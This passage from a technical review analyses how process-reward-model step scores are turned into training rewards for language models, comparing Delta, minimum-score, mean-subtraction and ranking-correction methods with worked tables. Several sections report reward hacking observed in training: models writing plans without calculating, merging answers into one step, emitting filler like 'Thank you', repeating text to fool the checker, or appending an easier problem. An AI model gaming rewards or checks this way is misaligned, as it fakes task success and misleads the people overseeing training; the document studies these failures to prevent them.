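The last step gets no PRM reward because the correctness reward already covers it. Every step before the last two gets its own score minus the next step's score. The PRM rewards telescope to the first step's score, S₁, so their total can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes.

Delta subtracts in the reverse order from potential-based shaping, which gives each step the later score minus the earlier one. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use software tools, follows the usual order. It has the model answer before and after a tool call and rewards the change in correctness, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 1. In Delta's order, the same change would be −1.

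### What Delta trains the model to do

Delta nevertheless doesn't train the model to make its solutions worse. A policy-gradient update uses the return-to-go, and under Delta that is

- step 1: (S₁ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₃) + S₃ = S₁
- step 2: (S₂ − S₃) + S₃ = S₂
- step 3: S₃
- step 4: 0,

plus the correctness reward in every case. Every step except the last is therefore credited with its own score, and later PRM scores don't affect it.

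The next table compares summing the step scores with correct shaping for a solution whose scores are 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The potential of the prompt is 0.5, the terminal potential is zero and γ = 1. The table omits the correctness reward.

| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Delta return-to-go | Shaping reward | Shaping return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
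| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Step 3 is the mistake. Shaping gives it a reward of −0.5, while Delta gives it 0.4 and gives the good step before it a bonus for the drop in score that follows. Delta's rewards therefore make sense only when summed.

With correct shaping, the return-to-go from a step is minus the score before that step, so it acts only as a baseline. With Delta, the return-to-go depends on the step itself, which is how the PRM influences training.

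But this update doesn't follow the gradient of the total return. Under Delta, the total PRM reward is S₁, which is fixed once the model has written its first step, so training should use the PRM for the first step and only correctness for the rest. Instead, it uses S₂ for the second step and S₃ for the third.

The discrepancy comes from a shortcut that is normally harmless. The exact policy gradient weights each step by the whole return, including rewards from earlier steps. Most programs leave out the earlier rewards because the present step can't affect them, so that they act as a baseline and add only noise. Under Delta, the reward for step 1 is S₁ − S₂, which does depend on step 2. With that reward included, the weight for step 2 is

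(S₁ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₃) + S₃ = S₁.

Leaving out the first difference, S₁ − S₂, removes −S₂, so the weight on step 2 is S₂. If the program assigned each difference one step later, when both scores are known, the total would be the same, but the return-to-go for step 2 would be S₁, a baseline because it doesn't depend on step 2. The PRM therefore affects the steps after the first only because Delta assigns each difference one step early.

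This also changes the explanation of why Delta works. The weight on a step can't grow with the number of steps after it, which matters more than the bound on total return that Gao and colleagues emphasise, because the update doesn't maximise that total. With summed scores, the first step of a hundred-step solution can have a return-to-go of 100 from the PRM alone, whereas under Delta it has at most 1.

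The model still has some incentive to keep writing, because the final step gets no PRM score. When the model could finish, a filler step that scores 0.9 gives a return-to-go 0.9 higher than finishing. With a weight of 5 on correctness, that gain outweighs a drop of up to 18 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The Delta run stayed stable for five epochs, so the incentive can't have been very strong in practice. Delta also leaves S₁ in the total, and S₁ differs between answers, so Delta can still change which answer is best, as a 2026 test in the next section confirms.

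Clip and Delta together gave the best greedy result, but beat the correctness reward alone by only 0.9 percentage points. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the combination changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points. Sampling accuracy rose for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The two methods prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little to the correctness reward.

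### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the summation itself. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished answers, they often judge each answer by its lowest step score, yet in training they add the scores up. The method in the paper, called PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return-to-go from step t is

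Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

The steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Later steps get nothing.

To avoid rewriting the training program, Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule by changing the rewards and then adding them up as usual. Each score is multiplied by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

rᵢ\* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/τ),

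where the sum in the denominator runs over all the steps. As τ approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the result is the exact minimum. They used τ = 0.1 in training.

Their example is a solution with three steps of planning followed by six of working. Their PRM, trained on human labels, can give negative scores, and here it gave them to the wrong steps. The table gives the return-to-go under summation and under the weighted rule with two values of τ.

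| Step | PRM score | Summed scores | Weighted, τ = 1 | Weighted, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
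| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Summing the scores makes the planning steps much more likely and the working steps less likely, including step 4, which was correct. A model can avoid the negative scores by planning and never calculating. The weighted rule makes every step less likely, much as rewarding only correct answers would when the answer is wrong.

The minimum also removes the reward for filler. Another step can lower the minimum or leave it where it is, but can't raise it.

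### Results with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of the reward used only the PRM, and another used only the correctness of the answer. A third used the PRM on all problems and added the correctness reward on a tenth of them.

Training on summed scores collapsed at about step 25, with or without the correctness reward. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Training on the minimum score was still stable after 200 steps in both cases. The table gives the average benchmark accuracy of the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each run.

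| Model | Before training | Correctness only | PRM only, minimum | PRM, minimum + correctness on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM runs also learned faster, and needed about 30 per cent as many steps to match the MATH accuracy of the correctness-only run.

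The 53.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks because most of the five-point lead over correctness alone comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined reward scored 82.5 per cent on that set and correctness alone scored 60, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was 0.6 points. The combined reward also led for the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and AMC accounts for little or none of those leads.

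The comparison with summation is much clearer, because the gap is nearly twenty points and summation failed almost immediately. But it does not establish that the number of steps was the cause, because this PRM could give negative scores, so unlike in Gao's experiment, adding a step did not always increase the total reward. In the example above, summation failed by rewarding planning and penalizing attempts to solve the problem.

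PURE has the same complication as Delta, because a step's changed reward depends on the scores of later steps. Suppose the first of two steps scores 0.5. If the second scores 0.9, the first is still the worst, and the exact rule gives the second a reward of 0. If the second scores 0.2, it becomes the worst and gets 0.2. The update therefore favours the worse second step, even though that step lowers the minimum from 0.5 to 0.2.

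Negative scores for errors avoid this, since a wrong step scored −0.7 gets a reward of −0.7 and a good one gets 0. The rule could therefore fail with a PRM whose scores all lie between 0 and 1. Rewarding each step with the change in the lowest score so far would work with either kind of PRM. In the example, the second step would then get 0 for a score of 0.9 and −0.3 for a score of 0.2, and the rewards would telescope.

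### Three ways to exploit the PRM

Cheng and colleagues describe three patterns of reward hacking. In the first, which summing the step scores encouraged, the model planned a solution but didn't carry it out. One model, asked to compute a trigonometric expression, wrote seven steps about which identities to apply and never put in a number.

In the second pattern, the model writes its whole answer as a single step. This happened when the program subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from the reward for every step. That average is not a proper baseline, because the total subtracted depends on how many steps the model writes. If the average is 0.1, an answer with one step loses 0.1 and an answer with ten steps loses 1 in total. The program recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. The problem was solved by using a baseline for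 each token, scaled by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

The third pattern is an answer with no solution, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so it can't take into account that nothing follows, and it gives these harmless phrases high scores. Taking the minimum score favors such answers, because every step of a real solution is another chance of a low score.

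This third pattern eventually ended every run that relied on the PRM alone. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it appeared at step 270, when the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The score of 49.3 per cent comes from a checkpoint chosen from that run, so it doesn't mean that training was safe to continue. Using the minimum delayed the failure from step 25 to step 270, and adding a correctness reward on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

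Even with that reward, doubling the PRM's weight led to a different collapse. At step 361 the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and by step 365 accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving such answers no reward barely helped, because the model began repeating itself in slightly different words, which the repetition detector missed.

How soon a model exploits a PRM also depends on how the PRM was trained. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports rapid reward hacking with a PRM trained on correctness labels. A PRM trained without labels, using its own base model's judgements of where the first error occurred, led to fewer and milder failures but did not eliminate them.

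### More steps, then only one

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of PRM in *ScalePRM*. It is a language model that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per problem, and compared several ways of using the marks.

One reward combined the verdict y (1 or 0) with the share of steps marked correct:

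0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where k of the n steps are correct. This is an average, so it doesn't grow automatically with length, but the model still learned to write more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, by breaking simple additions into several calculations. Extra correct steps dilute an error in the average. If one of ten steps is wrong, splitting the other nine into 29 raises the share from 0.9 to 0.97.

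That gain adds less than 0.03 to the reward, but GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which enlarges such small differences when all 16 answers get the same verdict, as it did with the prediction rewards in ALFWorld. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tested.

Another reward divided each step's mark, +1 or −1, by the number of steps and added up the results from that step onward. With this reward, the model did the opposite and put its entire solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to a single correct step earning 1/1, while each step of a longer solution earns only a fraction. But ten correct steps at 0.1 each also add up to 1, so the division alone can't explain why a one-step solution would earn a higher total.

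Standardisation is probably the other part of the explanation. Before adding up the rewards, the program subtracts the group's average step reward from every step. Suppose eight answers have one step, the other eight have ten, and the PRM marks every step correct, so that each answer's step rewards add up to 1. The average over all 88 steps is 16/88, or about 0.18. A one-step answer gets 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, and a ten-step answer gets 1 − 1.82 = −0.82, before the program divides by the spread. The same per-step penalty produced one-step answers in PURE.

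A third method gave each answer credit according to its verdict, but withheld it from wrong steps in above-average answers and from correct steps in below-average ones. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0 per cent, the highest of the four methods. But it had no penalty for extra steps, and solutions grew longer and longer. The PRM missed most of the errors in long solutions, so almost every step in an above-average answer kept its credit.

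The simplest reward used only the PRM's verdict. Training with it gave an average accuracy of 41.1 per cent on the same three benchmarks, compared with 38 per cent for training on the true answers. At first, the model learned to append a different problem that it could already solve. The PRM marked the whole response correct, and accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to responses with more than one final answer or with text after the final answer.

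### Later tests on other models and tasks

Experiments from 2026 found similar problems with newer models. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One of their baselines mixed the average PRM score with the correctness reward. Their own method uses the PRM only to find the first error in a wrong answer, which they take to be the first step that scores below 0.8. Tokens before that step get a credit of 0.5 and the rest get 0, while every token of a correct answer gets 1. The program then subtracts the group average. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

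| Model | Correctness only (GRPO) | Correctness + average PRM score | Credit up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding the average PRM score to the correctness reward made all three models worse. The decline was much smaller than the collapse under summed scores, but averaging still didn't make PRM scores a helpful reward.

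The method in the last column also made the models write more steps at first. A wrong answer could earn credit at most once, so the total was bounded, but the model could increase the number of tokens that received it. It did this by splitting a long step that contained an error into many short ones, so that most of the text came before the error. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by withholding credit from a stretch at the end of the correct part, as long as the prompt, so that short steps just before the error no longer earned anything.

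*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses summed PRM scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong and the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO. For each step, it sums the scores from that step to the end of the answer, then subtracts the group average and divides by the spread. With Qwen2.5 models, the paper reports average accuracy gains of about 20 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters and 12 per cent at 7 billion, with less reward hacking than when an overall PRM score replaces the correctness reward.

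Agrawal and colleagues prove that their update doesn't change if all the summed scores for a problem shift or stretch by the same amount. This doesn't protect against padding, which raises the sums for only the padded answer. Suppose two wrong answers have 4 and 12 steps, and every step scores 0.5. The sums run from 2 down to 0.5 in the short answer and from 6 down to 0.5 in the long one, and the average of all 16 sums is 2.75. The update then discourages every step of the short answer and encourages the first seven steps of the long one.

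The method therefore probably stays stable because it uses summed scores only for failed groups, in which every sampled answer is wrong. If any sampled answer is correct, the reward depends only on correctness, so padding doesn't increase the reward on problems the model can sometimes solve. The method still uses the summed scores often, because before training the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 46 per cent of the MATH problems.

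Rewarding each sentence separately can also encourage filler. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small reasoning models +1 for each sentence that agreed with a source text and −1 for each that didn't. The models wrote correct sentences that added no information. To counter this, the paper penalised correct sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, met a related problem when they trained models to criticise other models' answers. They found that rewarding recall, the share of a human critic's points that the model also made, tended to cause reward hacking. Making more points can never lower recall. They chose the F1 score instead, which also falls when the model makes points that the human didn't.

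Extra steps use up an agent's budget for finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents on the final result plus a step reward of fixed weight. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the reward for the result fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final edit, and they did worse than agents trained on the result alone on all but one type of task. Lowering the step reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem by limiting the extra guidance to early training.

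For much larger models, the closest evidence comes from a reward that doesn't use a PRM. *T1* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent on long command-line tasks and rewarded it for the number of tests its work passed. The paper warns that such a reward can lead an agent to prolong its attempts just to pass more tests, so that the number of turns grows uncontrollably. The main run nevertheless used the plain count with no length penalty. A count of passed tests is safer than a sum of prefix scores because it can't exceed the number of tests, and an agent can't raise it by adding turns that pass no new ones.

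## Converting arbitrary step rewards so that the best policy survives

Clip, Delta and the minimum rule each block some ways of collecting step scores, but none guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Other researchers have looked for general methods that take any extra reward and alter it so that the guarantee holds. They developed these methods on grids and video games, and applied two of them to PRMs in 2026.

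### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but many programs estimate the potential from the agent's own experience and revise it as they go. One published view was that such a potential has to settle before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it doesn't have to settle at all. Their shaping reward is

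F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves s, the program subtracts the potential that s had on arrival, even if it has since revised that potential. Each intermediate state therefore adds and subtracts the same number, and the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀), given the usual condition on the final state. They demonstrated the result with random potentials that never settled.

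The cancellation fails if the program subtracts the revised number instead. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, suppose the potential of B rises from 0.7 to 1 while the agent is there. If the program subtracts 0.7 when the agent leaves, the shaping rewards on the direct route still sum to −0.5. If it subtracts 1, they sum to 0.13 − 0.171 − 0.729 = −0.77. The extra loss of 0.27 is the rise of 0.3, discounted by one step. On a larger map, this loss would apply only to routes through B, so it could change which route is best.

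Programs that learn again from stored moves can break the rule by accident. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if a program uses a newer version of the potential for the state a move reaches but keeps the old value for the state it left. Recomputing both values with the current version gives correct shaping for that version, but the learner's target then changes with every revision. A PRM that scores a finished answer easily avoids mixing versions because the same version scores every prefix, even if developers retrain the PRM between batches of answers.

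### Learning a potential from advice

Designers often find it easier to reward actions than to rate states. Harutyunyan and colleagues, working with a 20-by-20 grid, used advice that gave the agent a point for every move right or down. When they added these points directly to the reward, the agent got trapped in a cycle. Turning such advice into a potential by hand can cancel it out, because if the advised action has a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the undiscounted difference between them is zero.

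Harutyunyan and colleagues had the program learn the potential instead. While the agent learns the task, a second table, Φ(s, a), learns the value of the advice with its sign reversed. Writing R† for the advice, the table converges to

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state and action).

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a) on average. In the corridor, suppose the advice is 1 for every rightward move and the agent always moves right. The learned potentials of moving right are then −2.71 in A, −1.9 in B and −1 in C. The shaping reward from A to B is 0.9 × (−1.9) + 2.71 = 1, as advised, and the other two moves also earn 1.

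An agent using this method reached the goal on the grid sooner than one without advice. On a pole-balancing task, the method beat four alternatives over 50 runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the best policy stays the same if the second table starts at zero.

That guarantee can't be right. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice, the agent maximises the task reward plus the advice, which is what sent the bicycle in circles. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. From step t onward, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ), where Φₜ is the table at step t. The proof used the starting table, Φ₀, which is correct only for the first move. Because Φₜ differs between actions, it can change their ranking.

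They confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and bad advice that gave a reward of 1 for every move away from it. The agent with the learned potential did not converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ back to the action values before each choice fixed the problem. But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice. Positive advice makes the potentials more and more negative, so the value added back was lower than the values used in earlier rewards, and the advised actions looked worse than they were.

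Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward only and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. The agent leans on the advice at first and ignores it by the end. It learned faster with good advice on the large grid and the pole task, and still found the shortest route on the small grid with bad advice.

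However, the designer has to decide when the advice should stop. On the small grid, it was best to phase out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the right setting in advance. The video-editing experiment in the previous section similarly lowered the weight of its step reward to zero early in training.

### Paying bonuses back later

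Some agents receive bonuses for exploring, for instance when they reach a rarely visited place or see something they failed to predict. These bonuses, known as intrinsic motivation, can distract the agent from the task. For example, an agent rewarded for surprises may stay in front of a screen that shows random images. Such bonuses usually depend on the agent's whole history, so a fixed potential over the states of the task can't reproduce them.

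Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect the step bonuses as usual, then subtract them all at the last step of the episode. If the return discounts later rewards, they enlarge the deduction so that the discounted sum is exactly zero. From step t onward, the remaining bonuses minus the deduction equal the negative of the bonuses already received, adjusted for discounting. The agent can no longer change that total, so the bonuses don't favour any action.

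The argument holds only if the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions, a condition called future-agnostic. Most exploration bonuses satisfy it. For text with γ = 1, the method is the same as using the running total of step rewards as the potential and setting the terminal potential to zero.

The bonuses can still help because the agent takes time to learn that they are deducted at the end of the episode, and it explores in the meantime. But the deduction makes the end of the episode, where the goal is, look very bad to the agent. Forbes and colleagues reduced this effect by subtracting the average bonus from every step, so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

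*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the longer paper, generalises the method and proves that the program may take each bonus back at any later step, or in parts, as long as it subtracts the whole bonus exactly once. The paper calls this generalized reward matching (GRM). The tests used a small grid in which the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal within 640 steps. The bonus shrank with each repeat visit to a place. The table gives the results for the largest bonus, with γ = 0.995.

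| Extra reward | Training steps before convergence | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | – |
| Bonus, never repaid | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus, repaid at the end | did not converge | – |
| Bonus minus average, repaid at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Bonus, repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Bonus, repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

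An agent that keeps its bonuses has an incentive to delay, and one such agent took 62 steps to reach a goal that others reached in about 36. Taking back each bonus after one step gave the shortest episodes but slow learning, probably because the agent soon learns that the bonuses bring no net gain. When the bonuses were taken back at the end, with the average subtracted, the agent learned fast but kept wandering. Its best policy was the same as without bonuses, but it hadn't found that policy after 10 million steps.

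### Correcting only what would change the ranking

These conversions did badly on a harder task, Montezuma's Revenge, in which agents hardly ever score without exploration bonuses. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, using random network distillation, which gives a bonus for observations that a small neural network predicts poorly. Neither repayment nor PIES did better than the plain bonus.

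The paper that introduces ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping) argues that the earlier methods remove more than they need to. Repayment makes the expected total of future bonuses the same for every action, and PIES eventually removes the bonuses altogether. To preserve the best policy, it is enough that the best actions still tie for first place and every other action stays below them. ADOPS changes a bonus only when it would break one of these conditions.

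Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.8 in task reward, and the bonuses that follow them add 0.1 and 0.25. The totals are 1.1 and 1.05, so the better action still has the higher total and the method changes nothing. If the bonuses after the worse action added 0.5, its total would be 1.3, and the method would lower that total to just under 1.1. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with this method did better than agents trained with the unmodified bonus.

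The program uses a critic's estimates of future task rewards and future bonuses to determine which action is better. If the critic ranks two actions wrongly, the correction preserves the wrong ranking. The guarantee also assumes that training ends in a stable policy, as Bahrpeyma notes. The method therefore offers a weaker assurance in practice than repayment, which is correct regardless of the agent's estimates.

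### Two conversions for process reward models

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts both GRM and ADOPS to models that receive a PRM score for each step and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Their version of GRM subtracts the answer's own mean step score from every step:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − (F₁ + … + F_T)/T.

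Subtracting the mean from scores of 1, 1 and −1, which is 1/3, gives 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The adjusted scores always sum to zero, so a solution with 140 filler steps gets the same PRM total as one with four good steps, and only correctness affects the total reward.

The formula assumes γ = 1, which also prevents the penalty needed to cancel an earlier bonus from growing with the delay between them. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 after 999 steps takes a penalty of about 2,300, because the penalty is discounted over those steps. At γ = 1, it takes a penalty of 0.1.

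This version of ADOPS doesn't need a critic, because text has no random transitions and the training program can compare actual totals from the finished answers. At each point in a solution, the method finds the highest PRM total that any correct continuation earns from there, or uses zero if that total is negative. It raises the PRM total of every correct continuation to that level and caps the total of every wrong one just below that level plus 1.

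As an example, we can apply the rule once, at the prompt, to two correct answers with PRM totals of 4 and 2 and two wrong answers with totals of 7 and 1. The reward of 1 for correctness brings the correct answers to 5 and 3, so the wrong answer with 7 has the highest raw total. The correction gives both correct answers 5, lowers the 7 to just under 5, and leaves the other wrong answer at 1, so both correct answers now lead by a small margin.

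Such a small lead preserves the best policy, but not the ranking of imperfect ones. A policy that always writes the first wrong answer earns almost 5. A policy that writes a correct answer half the time and the second wrong answer otherwise earns 3 on average, so training could move toward the policy that is never right. Subtracting the mean avoids this, because every policy's expected total then equals its accuracy.

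### Ranking 84,000 solutions

Forbes and colleagues used the VersaPRM dataset to measure how often step scores favour the wrong solution. It contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects. Each line of a solution is labelled 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. For each question, they found the solution with the highest total of step rewards plus the reward for correctness.

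A false positive here is a wrong solution that has the highest total for its question, and a false negative is a correct solution that doesn't. The figures are percentages of all the solutions, about 52 per cent of which were correct.

| Step reward | False positives | False negatives | Correct, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.2% | 44.8% | 7.4% | 44.6% |
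| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtracted (GRM) | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Ranking corrected (ADOPS) | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

With raw scores, about 86 per cent of the correct solutions did not get the highest total. Many probably scored below a longer correct solution, since each additional good line adds a point. But some scored below wrong solutions, and about 30 per cent of the solutions with the highest total were wrong.

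Delta's 13.5 per cent is probably not as bad as it looks. Its rewards add up to the score of the first step, so a correct solution with a good first line gets 2 and a wrong solution gets at most 1. A wrong solution can rank first only if no correct solution to the same question gets 2. Nearly all the correct solutions ranked first, so most of the false positives probably come from questions with no correct solution in the dataset. After mean subtraction, every wrong solution to such a question has a total of zero. The test selects the highest positive total, so none of these solutions counts as a false positive.

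Delta can still rank a wrong solution above a correct one. A correct solution that starts with a poor line gets 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong solution with a good first line gets 1. The false negatives show that Delta pushes some correct solutions out of first place, though this affects only 0.6 per cent of all solutions.

The zeros for the two new methods follow from their definitions. If the adjusted scores of every solution sum to zero, they can't change the ranking of totals, whatever the dataset contains. The study ranks existing solutions without training a model, so its results show that raw scores create a bad incentive, but not how a model would respond to the corrected ones.

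*G3PO* (2026) trained models with a related rule, under which the PRM can only reorder answers to which the verifier gave the same verdict. In runs on MATH three times as long as usual, accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for GRPO trained on the summed rewards. The mean PRM score rose in both cases, which suggests that the rule limits reward hacking without preventing it. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the PRM scores still determine which ones training encourages.

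### Credit within an answer

Step scores that sum to zero don't change the total reward, so they can affect training only through the credit each step receives. If training uses only one total reward for the whole answer, as GRPO usually does, the PRM has no effect.

If the program uses the return-to-go, the PRM does have an influence, but the guarantee no longer covers it. Write F̄ for the mean score. The adjusted scores from step t onward add up to

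(t − 1)F̄ − (F₁ + … + Fₜ₋₁).

The sum of earlier scores is fixed by the time the model writes step t, but the mean also depends on step t and later steps. A step therefore gets more credit if it, or any later step, raises the mean. Subtracting all the scores from the last step's reward avoids this, because the return-to-go from step t then depends only on earlier scores.

The table compares the two methods on an answer with three steps that score 0.5, followed by three filler steps that score 0.9. It leaves out the reward for correctness.

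| Step | PRM score | Reward, mean subtracted | Return-to-go | Reward, repaid at the end | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 (filler) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| 5 (filler) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| 6 (filler) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

Mean subtraction would give all three original steps a return-to-go of zero if there were no filler, but adding the filler makes the return-to-go positive for every step after the first and highest for the first filler step. It also grows with length. If twenty steps at 0.5 precede twenty filler steps at 0.9, the first filler step has a return-to-go of 4, four times the reward for a correct answer. Combining mean subtraction with the return-to-go could therefore bring back the padding that the method is supposed to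 prevent.

As with Delta, the cause is that the return-to-go leaves out earlier rewards, but here the mean makes those rewards depend on what the model writes later. Forbes and colleagues point out that their formula drops one of the future-agnostic conditions of the original GRM. Dropping it is harmless for the total reward and for an update that weights every step by the total, but not for an update that uses the return-to-go.

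Repayment at the end doesn't encourage filler, because the return-to-go at step 4 would be −1.5 whatever the model wrote there. The −1.5 acts as a baseline, so on average the PRM has no effect on what the model learns. A program with a critic could still get some guidance from the scores until the critic learned to predict the repayment, much as the agents in the key-and-door task did.

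## Using the estimated chance of success as the potential

The conversions in the previous section work with any step score, even a meaningless one. A natural potential for a reasoning model is the probability that it will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current text. This is the value of the prefix under the current policy when a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and γ = 1. The reward for each step is then the change in that probability.

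Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. The chance is 0.5 after its first step, 0.4 after the second and 0.9 after the third, and the fourth step gives the correct answer.

| Step | Chance of success | Task reward | Total reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 → 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 → end (potential 0) | 1 | 0.1 |

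The rewards add up to 0.8, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the prompt's potential of 0.2. If the fourth step had given a wrong answer, it would have earned −0.9 and the total would have been −0.2. The two totals differ by 1, as they would without shaping.

Some programs set the potential of a finished answer to its actual result, 1 or 0, and also keep the outcome reward. A correct answer then earns 1.8 in total and a wrong one −0.2. This breaks the rule that the terminal potential must be zero, but it does no harm because it only doubles the outcome reward. Using an *estimated* chance of success instead could do harm, because a wrong answer that looks right would keep its high potential.

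If the probabilities are exact, they work like the exact critic in GAE, and the shaping reward averages zero over the steps the model might take from any point. For example, if the chance of success is 0.4 and a third of the possible next steps raise it to 0.9, the others must lower it to 0.15 on average. A policy gradient can use this information only if the program credits each step mainly with its own change in potential, because any correct potential acts only as a baseline when each step gets the full return.

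### What sampling costs

Sampling several continuations from a prefix gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5, four continuations give a standard error of 0.25 and twenty give 0.11. The estimated change across a step has a larger error because it combines two estimates. Measuring a change of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 continuations from the prefix before the step and another 200 from the prefix after it.

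Noise in the estimates moves credit between neighbouring steps without changing the total. If sampling put the chance after step 2 at 0.6 instead of 0.4, step 2 would earn 0.1 and step 3 would earn 0.3, and the sum would still be 0.8. But noise does inflate the total if the program rewards rises and ignores falls. If the true chance stayed at 0.5 and the program estimated it from four fresh continuations at each prefix, a step that changes nothing would earn about 0.14 on average from noise alone, and a model could collect that for every filler step.

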